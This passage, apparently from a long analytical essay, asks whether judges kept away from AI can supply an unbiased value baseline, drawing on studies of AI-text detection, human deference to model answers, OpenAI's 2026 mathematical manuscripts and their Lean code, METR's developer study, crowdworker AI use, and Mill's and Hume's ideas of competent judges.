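Annotator 3 did well until the researchers switched to o1-pro, then caught only 5 of the model's 30 articles in one batch and none in the next. Annotator 3 had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The failure didn't show in the majority vote because the other four annotators adapted. An institution that appointed one experienced AI user to its panel could have picked Annotator 3, and nothing in the earlier batches would have revealed the problem.

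The results for Claude are more encouraging, since three of the four annotators who had never used it still caught at least 96.7% of its articles. Familiarity with one model therefore often carries over to another, so a judge's experience is less likely to become useless with every new release.

Russell and colleagues did not randomly assign people to use or avoid AI. They found one annotator who scored almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. People who edit and write with AI for a living may be closer readers than the others, and might have done well without ever using it. The comparison between users and non-users also included only nine people and 60 articles.

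Even if using AI did produce the skill, people may be able to acquire it in other ways. The researchers suspect that explicit training would make annotators better, and they compiled the experienced annotators' clues into a guidebook, which they tried on language models. It raised the share of AI articles that GPT-4o caught from 42% to 78% when the model reasoned step by step, but GPT-4o also wrongly flagged more human articles. It did not raise the share that o1 caught. The researchers did not test the guidebook on people with no experience of AI. If it worked for them, the premise that familiarity comes only from use would be false, and a panel could learn the usual signs from a short course.

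Recognizing that an AI wrote something is also different from judging whether it is correct. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their annotators seldom relied on it. More than half of the annotators' explanations mentioned vocabulary, and about a third mentioned sentence structure. The annotators came closest to judging accuracy when they noticed quotations that all sounded alike and suspected that the AI had made them up. Judges in the hospital case already know that an AI wrote the report. They need to find faults such as unfinished analyses and invented references, and skill at recognizing AI prose may not help with either.

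### Using AI without knowing the subject

The experiments in *Confirmation bias* suggest that exposure to AI cannot replace domain knowledge either. The researchers began by re-examining a well-known 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. People seemed to be overseeing the model successfully by questioning it and catching its mistakes.

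Based on the transcripts, the researchers suggest another explanation for the results on the test's factual multiple-choice questions. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. People sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none.

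That strategy can beat both the person and the model without any checking. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives 55% correct. The model gets 70% right, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the questions. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest, she scores 82%. But if a better model correctly answers every question she knows, the pair scores the same as the model.

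The reanalysis does not prove that participants did this. People may send more messages about harder questions, and that alone would link long conversations to wrong answers. But the researchers found no such link in the other part of the test, where participants had five minutes to answer questions about long stories. Few could have known those answers themselves, so the strategy would have helped little there.

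A group of 192 people answered difficult two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Those who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Others also read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's own score.

The main study gave participants much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each of two options was to be correct, then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI and gave a final estimate. Half the participants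 also received a list of questions to look into, generated by GPT-4.

The list did not help. The people who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Before seeing its answer, participants had been close to guessing. Their average estimate gave the correct option a probability of about 54% (converted from the researchers' log-odds scale). Seeing the answer and doing the research raised their accuracy to about the model's level, but not above it.

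They also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had concluded that it must be right. Someone who knows surgery can look for the complication that would rule an answer out, but someone who doesn't will read about the condition in general, find nothing that obviously conflicts with the answer, and take this as confirmation. Experts later examined the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that, on average, only 39% of its suggested lines of research would have pointed a non-expert toward the right answer.

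This supports the claim that exposure without domain knowledge leads to deference, but does not test it directly, because the study had no expert comparison group. Participants who reported some legal or medical experience did not do significantly better than the rest, though their experience may fall well short of a specialist's. The researchers say the bias might be weaker in expert judges. Participants also read only one system's answers for a few weeks, which is much less exposure than years of daily use.

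The experiments also used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current systems answer far more questions of this kind correctly. People who deferred to a stronger model would score better, but they would have fewer mistakes to practise on and more reason to trust the model when it was wrong.

Specialists might use AI help better, because they may notice when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* cites a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, which include judging. But where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, and where the AI outperformed people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

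Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the most recent ones no longer showed an average loss. If the pattern still holds, checking with AI helps specialists most in the work they already do better than the tool. Even then, AI can mislead them, as its prompts misled the breast-screening specialists in Sánchez's review.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics is a harder test, because in autumn 2026 specialists had to judge a lot of advanced AI work at once. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The results came from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

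OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, names no outside mathematician who had checked the proofs. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release them, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Much of the checking was therefore left to whoever chose to read the manuscripts.

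A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Experts found the error, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

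Infobae also relays what several mathematicians told *Scientific American*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible. As a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin, according to the translation of Lee's article in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*

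Deleting such a paper is usually sensible when a human wrote it. Someone who has solved a famous problem can normally explain the solution to other specialists, so an unreadable paper is probably wrong. The rule is much less reliable for AI output, because a model may find a correct proof and write it up badly. Judges do need familiarity with AI output here, because one who knew only human mathematics might reject good work, and years of experience in the subject could even make that mistake more likely.

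AI checks of the manuscripts can also go wrong. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already public, about the results, its response described at least one of the most prominent as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may have found a real flaw, or it may have rejected an extraordinary claim it couldn't check. Only someone who knows the mathematics can find out which, so the response is of little use to a judge who doesn't.

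It is also hard to learn from this release how often the model fails or what its failures look like. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, so even someone who studied all 722 manuscripts would have seen only a selection of its best work. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model could not solve.

### What a proof checker can settle

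Many of the manuscripts come with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. A judge who can rely on Lean doesn't need to know where AI proofs tend to go wrong, which removes part of the need for familiarity with AI. Lean is also not an AI model, so a panel could run it without using AI.

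But only about 42% of the main results have Lean code, according to Infobae. Leech and colleagues describe these as complete certificates of correctness, but add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a count from the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem.

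One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. The Xena Project calls this an impressive achievement in itself, and notes that OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. A judge who checked only that the code ran without errors could believe that Lean had verified the conjecture.

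Comparing a formal statement with the original problem takes domain knowledge. On 26 October OpenAI announced another result, about the Yang-Mills theory in physics, and said that it included a proof that the theory exists, which is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code, released later, proves a weaker kind of existence. The official problem description does not accept that kind as a solution unless the solver also proves further properties. This is one critic's hostile reading, but it shows that people can still dispute whether a proof solves the original problem after a computer has checked every step.

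Lean code can prove a paper's theorem without checking the paper's own proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof of this, in which they factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor could be negative. But x − 1 is negative when x is below 1, and the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factorisation, and Lean accepted that proof even though the one they had written was still wrong.

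Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced the result in September with a paper and Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the code requires five. This stronger assumption means the code proves less than the paper claims at that point. In another place, the paper and the code differ in both the estimate and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say the code shows that the theorem is true but gives no assurance about the paper's argument, though they do not say the paper is wrong.

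According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. In that case the theorem is proved, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that nobody has verified. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told a meeting at the Royal Society that the AI companies were doing only part of the job.

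Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. In their analysis, resolving the ambiguities in such language is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This does not prevent specialists from comparing an individual paper with its code.

In the Navier-Stokes comparison, specialists used AI to check AI. They told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them and asked it to point out discrepancies. In under four minutes it identified the extra derivative and the lines of code responsible. A model may simply agree with a suspicion stated in its prompt, so the answer alone would prove little, but the specialists could compare those lines with the paper themselves. Mathematicians without AI could have made the same comparison more slowly. The tool was useful because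 the specialists knew which lemma to ask about and could recognise a correct answer.

Lean therefore removes the need to know how AI goes wrong inside a proof, but judges now have to know that an AI may prove something other than what its paper says. Few other fields have a tool like Lean. No program can certify that a survival model will make good predictions about next winter's patients, so the judges in the hospital case would depend much more on their own knowledge of AI's mistakes.

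### Outdated knowledge and unchecked work

The same releases show how quickly domain knowledge can go out of date. On 26 October OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had long assumed this hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof is correct, a referee who hasn't heard of it could reject a fast new algorithm as impossible, even one written by a person.

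A panel could avoid that mistake without using AI. A colleague could tell its members that the hypothesis had fallen, just as most scientists learn of results outside their speciality without reading the original papers. Isolated judges' domain knowledge does go stale, but they can keep up with results more easily than with methods, because to understand how someone reached a result they must read AI-written work or depend on people who have. The same would be true in medicine, though treatments may not change as fast as mathematics did that autumn.

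Specialists exposed to AI don't always understand the new methods either. OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, removed technical obstacles from the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim. But the proof was still unchecked in late November, and Kim doubted that anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*. He could use the result without being able to say why it was true. A colleague kept away from AI would lose the result but, in this case, very little understanding.

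Part of the difficulty is that too few experts have time to check the results. Major results usually take months or years of expert review, according to International Business Times. If each of the 372 problems took one specialist six months, checking the whole release would take 186 years of work. Two hundred specialists could finish in about a year, but they would have to stop their own research. Famous results get attention sooner. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, researchers verified it within about a week, according to 72news.ru.

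It is harder to show that some of this work is impossible to check without AI, however much time people have. The strongest candidate is OpenAI's 1,147-page explanation of its Yang-Mills result. The company gave it to a committee of five physicists, who said they would "like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. When the committee published the Lean code, other groups had AI agents writing explanations of the proof within hours, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. This shows that AI is a much faster way to get an explanation. Nobody knows whether physicists working without AI would eventually have understood the proof, because hardly anyone has a reason to try.

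Mathematicians can wait until they are convinced, but in the hospital case patients will need beds this winter. If judges need three years to check the survival model by hand, they are in practice leaving the decision to someone else.

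## Who agrees to stay unexposed, and for how long

An institution can't force people to give up AI, so an unexposed panel will consist of volunteers. If they differ from the people who refuse, the panel will differ from everyone else before isolation has had any effect. This selection effect can affect the panel's values, because people who distrust AI may be more willing to join, and its competence, because the specialists who refuse may be the ones who know the newest methods.

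### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when studying programmers. In its first experiment, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment that August to see whether newer tools had changed this. In February 2026, it called the second experiment's results an unreliable signal (METR, 2026).

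The second experiment had 57 developers, 10 from the first study and 47 new ones. They listed more than 800 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers then recorded how long the work took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

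In the raw data, the returning developers were about 18% faster with AI and the new ones about 4% faster, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR infers that the true gain is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are those likely to benefit most from AI, but it does not claim to know how much larger. It also thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR attributes the selection mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but says the pay cut probably contributed. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to participate. That overstates the problem, since 57 developers did participate.

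METR's experiment is a better guide to whether people will join a panel than to what the members will be like, because METR did not measure anyone's values. It asked developers to give up AI on about half the tasks they submitted. A panel would ask its members to give up AI at home as well as at work, perhaps for years, so refusals could be more common. But developers without AI lost time on projects they cared about, while a judge whom a hospital pays by the hour loses little by reading slowly.

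Self-selection could make the panel more or less competent. Specialists who are confident in their unaided skill may be happy to join, and those who have come to depend on AI may refuse, which would give the panel more unaided skill than average. But the refusers may also include people who use AI because they keep up with their field, and without them the panel could be less up to date.

Developers' choice of tasks is a more direct warning. Panel members who could choose their cases would probably avoid the thousand-page reports, and the panel's record would look good because it had judged only work that is easy to check by hand. If the hospital assigned the cases instead, METR's experience suggests that some members would leave the hard ones unfinished.

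### A panel of wary people

Suppose half of a population is wary of AI and the other half is keen on it. If 60% of the wary and 20% of the keen agree to join a panel, then out of every 100 people, 30 wary ones and 10 keen ones join, so the panel is 75% wary.

This matters because wary and keen people may disagree about other things too. Suppose 70% of the wary and 40% of the keen think a doctor should always be able to overrule the hospital's rule for allocating beds. Then 55% of the whole population holds this view, compared with 62.5% of the panel. An institution that compared the two could conclude that AI had changed the public's values, when the whole gap came from who joined the panel.

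There is some evidence that people who avoid AI differ in their values. An article from Stanford's business school describes research on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. About two-thirds of respondents had never used AI to write answers to open-ended survey questions, often for moral reasons, such as believing it would be cheating. Men, Republicans, Black participants and college graduates were more likely to say they had used it.

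A panel of abstainers might therefore have stricter views about honesty than the public and a different political balance. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, says the results are a snapshot and may change as the technology spreads. The results also cover only AI help with surveys, and some people who refused it there may use AI for other things.

### Whether members keep their promise

People who join may not stay unexposed. Researchers who pay online workers to answer questions already face this problem, because they often want to know what people think without AI.

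Simply asking people not to use AI may achieve little. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 720 Prolific workers summarise medical abstracts (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% of the summaries came from AI. When the instructions told workers not to use it, the estimate was 24.0%. It fell to about 16% when the researchers also blocked copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. These estimates are approximate because they depend on a program that recognises AI text. Asking workers afterwards didn't help much either, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the strictest checks admitted using AI.

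Later studies found less AI use on Prolific, though with different tasks. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as repeated copying and pasting. They asked 50 people not to use AI and flagged none of them, compared with 8% of the 50 people who received no such request. With groups that small, the difference could be due to chance. They flagged 83.7% of participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a rival platform, but did not test the request there.

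*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants. About 9% submitted answers they had probably not written themselves, despite measures to deter this.

The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 pieces of work they had submitted on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. But 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission. The true rate of AI use may be higher, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have.

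Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 cases in which a worker used ChatGPT although the study's instructions forbade it. In all 60 cases that reached a payment decision, the worker was paid. The researchers can't say how often workers break such bans, because they seldom knew a study's rules. More than half of the assisted submissions involved subjective answers such as attitudes and preferences, the kind an institution would want from an unexposed panel.

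For a panel, the share of people who ever use AI matters more than the share of answers it affects, because one long conversation could influence a member's later verdicts. Use is concentrated among a few workers, so an institution could remove most of the problem by removing a few members, but it would have to identify them first. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers and concluded that nobody can yet reliably tell people's own written answers from AI-assisted ones. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use.

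Panel members would know the institution and understand why it wanted them to abstain from AI, so they would have more reason to keep their word than anonymous workers earning a few dollars. Even so, some conference reviewers have broken a promise not to use AI, and a panel member's promise would apply to everything she does for months or years. A hospital could supervise judges while they read a case, but not at home.

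### Influence on people who don't use AI

A member who keeps her promise will still talk to colleagues who use AI and read what they write. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked for signs that AI's vocabulary is spreading into ordinary speech. They counted words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate", in 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. They chose unscripted conversations so that speakers would not be reading text a chatbot had written.

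As a group, these words became moderately more common, while their synonyms barely changed. But of the 20 words that occurred, 14 became more common and 6 less common, and only 7 of the changes were individually statistically significant. "Surpass" more than doubled in frequency, while "crucial" fell by about a quarter.

This suggests that AI's wording can reach people who don't use AI, but it doesn't show that this has happened. Many people on science and technology podcasts probably use AI themselves, and nobody knows how their speech would have changed without it. Picking up a word is also a much smaller change than a change in values.

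The two could be connected when wording affects how people see a choice. In the earlier example, the doctor's assistant always described benefit in years of life saved. A panel member who never uses the assistant will still read the policies he drafts and hear the phrase in meetings. After a year she may find it natural to compare patients by years of life saved, which favours the young. Keeping her from AI tools would not prevent this, and she could not do her job without reading her colleagues' documents.

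### An ageing panel

Selection and competence both become harder to manage over time. An intensive-care specialist who joins in 2026 and serves until 2031 will know less and less about how her colleagues work, for the reasons given earlier. She can be replaced, but the supply of replacements is shrinking. About 63% of the online workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed in 2026 used ChatGPT at least weekly. Some of the rest probably use another chatbot or read AI summaries in search results, so fewer than 37% are probably unexposed.

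Specialists are even scarcer. For example, if a region had 200 intensive-care specialists, 40 of whom had never used AI, and half of those agreed to serve, it would have 20 candidates for a panel of 12. If the number of non-users then halved every two years and half still agreed to serve, only 5 candidates would be available after four years.

The remaining candidates will also be less typical. When few people use AI, someone may avoid it out of habit or because nobody has offered it to them. When almost everyone uses it, the people who still avoid it will mostly have a strong reason. In the earlier example, suppose that by the second intake only 40% of the wary and 5% of the keen are willing to join. The new panel is 89% wary, and the share who want doctors to be able to overrule the rule rises from 62.5% to about 67%, although nobody has changed their mind.

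The panel's average age may also rise. Veselovsky and colleagues found that younger workers were more likely to use AI for the task they studied, and medical students now learn with AI. If most candidates are near retirement, the panel will have few young members when it considers whether a patient's age should affect who gets a bed.

### Weighting and short terms

One reply is that the institution can correct for having too few keen members on the panel by giving their answers more weight, as survey researchers routinely do with unbalanced samples. In the example, counting each keen member three times as much as each wary one would bring the panel's support for letting doctors overrule the rule back to 55%, the same as the population's.

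Weighting works only if the people keen on AI who joined the panel think like those who refused. They may not, since someone who likes AI but will give it up for years is unusual. Suppose 60% of the panel's keen members want doctors to have the last word, compared with 40% of keen people in general. The panel's unweighted figure is then 67.5%. Weighting lowers it to 65%, which is still 10 points too high.

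The institution could give the refusers a short questionnaire to find out how they differ from those who agree. A questionnaire can reach people who would never give up AI, and METR (2026) used one to ask 349 technical workers how much value AI added to their work. However, the refusers' answers would reflect any influence AI had already had on them.

Weighting is also awkward for a small panel. In a panel of 12 with 9 wary members and 3 keen ones, counting each keen vote three times would give each keen member a sixth of the total, so one of them changing her mind would move the result by almost 17 points. Weighting also wouldn't change the discussion, where nine wary people would still be talking to three keen ones. And it can't supply missing competence, for example if no member can check the survival model.

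Another reply is to shorten the term. METR suggests that shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would get more people to comply. In the example, if a well-paid term of three months persuaded 40% of keen people to join instead of 20%, the panel would be 60% wary, and its figure would fall from 62.5% to 58%. A short term would also leave members' knowledge little time to go out of date.

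But short terms need many more people. A panel of 12 that changes every three months needs 48 members a year, and the region in the example has only 20 candidates who have never used AI. The institution would have to recruit people who use AI and ask them to stop for a while. Three months without AI might be enough for them to recover their unaided skill, but their answers would still reflect any change AI had already made to their values.

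The institution could instead recruit willing people first and draw lots to decide who gives up AI. The two groups would then differ at first only by chance, so any later difference would be easier to attribute to AI. METR considered a similar design, in which each developer would use AI for all their tasks or for none, and expected it to make the selection of developers worse. Volunteers would have to accept an even chance of losing AI completely, so the results would apply only to people willing to do that.

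## Whether unexposed judges can speak for values alone

Even if an institution recruits a fair sample of people and every member keeps the promise to avoid AI, the panel would know less than other judges about how AI work fails. The institution therefore has to decide what to ask it. One proposal is to have the unexposed panel supply the value baseline while judges who use AI supply informed judgment.

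The argument for asking unexposed judges only about values has two premises. A verdict depends on what a judge values and what the judge believes is true, and exposure to AI can change both. So when exposed and unexposed judges disagree, the disagreement shows value drift only if the two groups know the same things. If exposure changed only what judges know, there would be no value drift to detect, and if it changed only their values, the unexposed judges would know as much as anyone and could decide whole cases themselves.

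### Two numbers behind a verdict

A new fact can reverse a choice without changing what the person cares about. A post about machine ethics that crazy88 co-wrote on the online forum LessWrong gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach.

A commenter on the post suggests a procedure for this: model how a person makes decisions, separate her ultimate values from her beliefs about the world, replace those beliefs with accurate ones, and run the decision again. The commenter admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that it would be hard to get coherent advice from it.

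Judges can at least report their beliefs and values separately. Suppose the hospitals in the intensive-care example now give out beds in order of arrival. Whether a judge approves the proposed rule then depends on two numbers. One is how many extra lives she expects the rule to save each winter, which is a belief. The other is how many extra lives it would have to save each winter for her to give up order of arrival, which reflects her values. She approves the rule if the first number is at least as large as the second.

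One judge would support the rule only if it saved at least 20 lives. She expects it to save 10, so she votes against it. A colleague also requires 20 but expects 30, so he votes for it. They have the same values and disagree only about the survival model. Another judge requires 40 and expects 50, so he also votes for the rule, although he cares far more about order of arrival than either of the others. An institution that recorded only the votes would get the judges' values wrong.

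Ordinary medical language can make it hard to separate the factual part of a verdict from the value judgment. A doctor who calls a treatment futile is estimating its chance of success and also judging that chance too small to pursue. "Frail" and "poor quality of life" can combine the two parts in the same way. The first premise is therefore sound, but that doesn't guarantee that judges can separate the two parts of their own verdicts.

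### From a 30-point gap to a 15-point gap

Suppose the institution asks large groups of exposed and unexposed judges to vote on the rule. Half of each group votes after a briefing on the case that covers how the model works and where its data are thin. The other half votes without one. The approval rates are invented.

| | Unexposed judges | Exposed judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without briefing | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
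| With briefing | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

The briefing raises approval by 20 points among unexposed judges and by 5 among exposed judges. If it changed only beliefs, this suggests that half of the original gap was a difference in knowledge, because the judges who knew least about the model moved most. But the briefing described every benefit in lives saved, which might also have made order of arrival seem less important.

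The remaining 15 points have at least two explanations. One is that the briefing may not have conveyed everything the exposed judges knew. Suppose that, after reading it, unexposed judges expect the rule to save 20 lives and exposed judges expect 35. Suppose also that in both groups, 50% of judges would support the rule if they expected it to save 20 lives, and 65% would if they expected it to save 35. Then 50% of unexposed judges and 65% of exposed judges would vote for the rule, although the two groups have the same values.

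Alternatively, the briefing may have worked, so everyone now expects 35 lives. Half of the unexposed judges would accept the rule for that number, compared with 65% of the exposed judges. The votes are the same as before, but the gap now comes from values.

| Explanation of the 15 points | Lives that unexposed judges expect | Lives that exposed judges expect | Unexposed judges who would approve if certain of 35 lives | Exposed judges who would approve if certain of 35 lives |
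|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the briefing did not carry | 20 | 35 | 65% | 65% |
| Different values | 35 | 35 | 50% | 65% |

The last two columns show how to tell the explanations apart. The institution can ask every judge whether she would approve the rule if she were certain it would save 35 lives. If the gap disappears, it came from different beliefs about the model. If it stays at 15 points, the judges weigh lives against order of arrival differently. If it only shrinks, both explanations are partly true.

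Even a gap that remains after this question might not be drift. An exposed judge may have seen families calmly accept a similar rule's decisions, and so required fewer lives saved before approving this one. She would have learned something that isn't reflected in the number 35. A judge's values may also have changed in a way she would have endorsed beforehand, or the groups may have differed before anyone used AI because of who agreed to join.

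Equal approval rates can also hide a difference in values. Suppose exposed judges know more about the model's flaws and expect it to save only 20 lives, while unexposed judges expect 35. If half of each group approves, the typical exposed judge is willing to give up order of arrival to save 20 lives, while the typical unexposed judge requires 35. The exposed judges' knowledge lowers their approval, and their values raise it by the same amount.

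Small panels also make drift hard to measure. With 20 judges in each briefed group, approval rates of 50% and 65% mean 10 and 13 votes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would still run from about 1.5 to 28.5 percentage points. Measuring drift would take far more people than an institution would normally put on a panel.

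### What a briefing can move

Deliberative polls give some idea of how far opinions can move when people learn more about an issue. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced background material, let them question experts and discuss the issues in small moderated groups, and then repeat the survey. In September 2019 James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the method, and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend. The project, America in One Room, covered five issues, including immigration and health care. A control group that did not attend answered the same questions before and after the event.

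Some opinions changed a lot. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. The control group changed much less, so events in the news that month are unlikely to explain the shift. A 20-point rise among briefed judges is plausible by comparison.

The control group shows the effect of the whole weekend, but not of the information alone. Participants also spent days talking with people who disagreed with them, and they ended up with warmer feelings toward supporters of the other party, which facts about immigration policy would hardly explain. A changed answer about immigration, like a changed vote on the bed rule, may come from a new belief or from a new view of what matters. An institution that copied the method would learn how far a briefing and a discussion together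 move its judges, but it would still need to ask them about beliefs and values separately.

### Experience as a qualification

Some knowledge may not fit into a briefing, however well written. *Transformative Experience* (Crockett, 2026) describes experiences that teach people things they could not have learned any other way and that change their core preferences, values and priorities. Having a child is the usual example. Reading AI-written reports is a much milder experience, but working with AI for years may have a little of the same effect. If it does, the remaining 15 points could be both knowledge and a change in values, because the judge acquired both through the same experience.

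Villiger (2024) points out that a person facing such an experience has to choose among her past, present and future preferences, usually without knowing what the future ones will be. An institution with two panels can at least ask people on both sides of the change, but it still has to decide whose preferences should count.

John Stuart Mill trusted people who have experienced two pleasures to judge which is better. He held that one pleasure is better in quality than another, not just greater in amount, if all or almost all of these people decidedly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, calls this the competent judges test and credits it with helping to inspire later theories about what is good for a person.

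By Mill's standard, a doctor who has never used AI cannot compare working with it and working without it, and neither can a young doctor who trained with AI from the start. A competent judge is someone who practised for years without AI and then for years with it, so no one on an unexposed panel would be competent to judge that question.

Mill's test applies only partly to the hospital case. Mill set moral obligation aside, but who should get the last bed is a moral question. He also trusted that experiencing one option would leave people fit to judge the other. If using AI tools has led a doctor to care mainly about speed, she may prefer working with them for that reason, and the test would still count her preference in full.

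Hume saw in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that experience alone does not make a good critic. The essay looks for a standard by which to judge between people's widely varying tastes. Searle (2017) lists the five qualities that Hume's good critic needs: strong sense, delicacy of imagination, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice. *Literary Criticism of David Hume* (2017) explains that practice matters because repeated contact with works of art refines a critic's feeling for them.

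An unexposed panel lacks practice with AI work, and exposed judges may lack freedom from prejudice. Putting both groups on one panel would not satisfy Hume, who wanted both qualities in the same person. A vote by twelve inexperienced judges and twelve biased ones could combine the weaknesses of both groups.

But Hume's demands conflict less than they seem to. He meant practice in looking at works and responding to them oneself. A judge gets that practice if she reads fifty AI-written reports and writes her own verdict on each. She gets very little of it if she asks an assistant to draft her verdicts, although she may then be more exposed to AI.

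Hume also proposed answering a bad critic by showing him a principle of art, with examples he could test against his own experience. Exposed judges could do something similar for a panel by showing it several AI reports and letting its members find the gaps, instead of telling them that such reports tend to hide unfinished analyses. This might pass on part of what experience teaches, which would shrink the share of the 15 points that a briefing can't reach.

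### The fully informed judge

Later philosophers went further than Mill and held that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and every life open to her. An institution could borrow the idea by asking what its unexposed judges would decide if they knew everything the exposed judges know. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the philosophers' account is unworkable.

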